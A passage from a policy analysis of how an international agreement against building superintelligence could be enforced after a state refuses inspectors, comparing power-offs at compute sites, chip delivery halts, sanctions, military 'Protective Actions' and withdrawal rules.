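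Halting chip deliveries works more slowly. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes a type of machine needed to produce them. Their draft presumes approval for chip sales between members and refusal for sales to outsiders, so an agreement could treat a state that refuses access as an outsider. If chips last four years, a country that only replaces old ones would lose about 2% of its computing power for each month without deliveries.

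AI Frontiers also suggests export controls, or even sabotage of key suppliers, if either power refuses inspectors or withdraws their access. These measures would hurt China more than the United States, because China could hardly persuade Taiwanese and Dutch companies to stop supplying American customers. China would therefore probably not accept a chip embargo as the main penalty.

Broader sanctions reach the whole economy, but under the November draft the council can only "call for" them, and only by consensus. A reversed vote doesn't work in a council of two, because either member could impose sanctions on the other at will, just as it could order inspections. A standing panel with a majority of outsiders, like the one proposed for access disputes, would have to decide instead.

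The draft allows "Protective Actions", including hacking and military strikes, only on credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The acting state must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that explicit rules deter violations better than unspoken threats and make misuse less likely.

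| Consequence | Could it start automatically? | Can it be reversed after a mistake? | Who reviews it in the November draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified power-off | Yes, after the access deadline | Within hours, apart from lost income | The technical body, subject to either power's veto |
| Halt to chip deliveries | Yes, if suppliers' governments agree in advance | Deliveries can resume, but lost months are gone | No specific review |
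| Sanctions | Only under a reversed vote | In law, though lost trade may not return | The council, by consensus |
| Protective Actions | No | Partly for hacking, not for deaths or destroyed buildings | The council, afterwards, by consensus |

A sensible sequence would start with the measures that are easiest to undo. The site's chips would be switched off when the 24-hour deadline passed, deliveries would stop after a week, and sanctions would follow after a month. The panel could halt any step if the host offered an adequate substitute, and all the measures would end once inspectors had finished their work and found no violation. Iraq had a weaker assurance that its sanctions would end, because the ban on its exports could be lifted only if the Security Council agreed that it had disarmed, and any permanent member could veto that. The weakness of this sequence is that a government might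 accept a month with the site's chips off to protect a finished model.

Force should not be part of this sequence. The draft expects states to try sanctions and other measures first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". When training runs last three days, a government could call almost any suspicion time-sensitive. If a refusal also counted as credible evidence, a host protecting an ordinary military secret could face an air strike within days. Because the council reviews the strike by consensus, an attacking power could veto a finding against itself. An agreement could prevent much of this by stating that a refusal justifies only reversible measures.

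A refusing state might also try to leave the agreement, as North Korea did a month after the inspection request. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and obliges the departing state to cooperate while the others make sure it can't build superintelligence. But a state that has just refused inspectors may not cooperate with this either. In 12 months, 10,000 H100s could complete about 125 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the power should stay off and deliveries should stay halted throughout the notice period.
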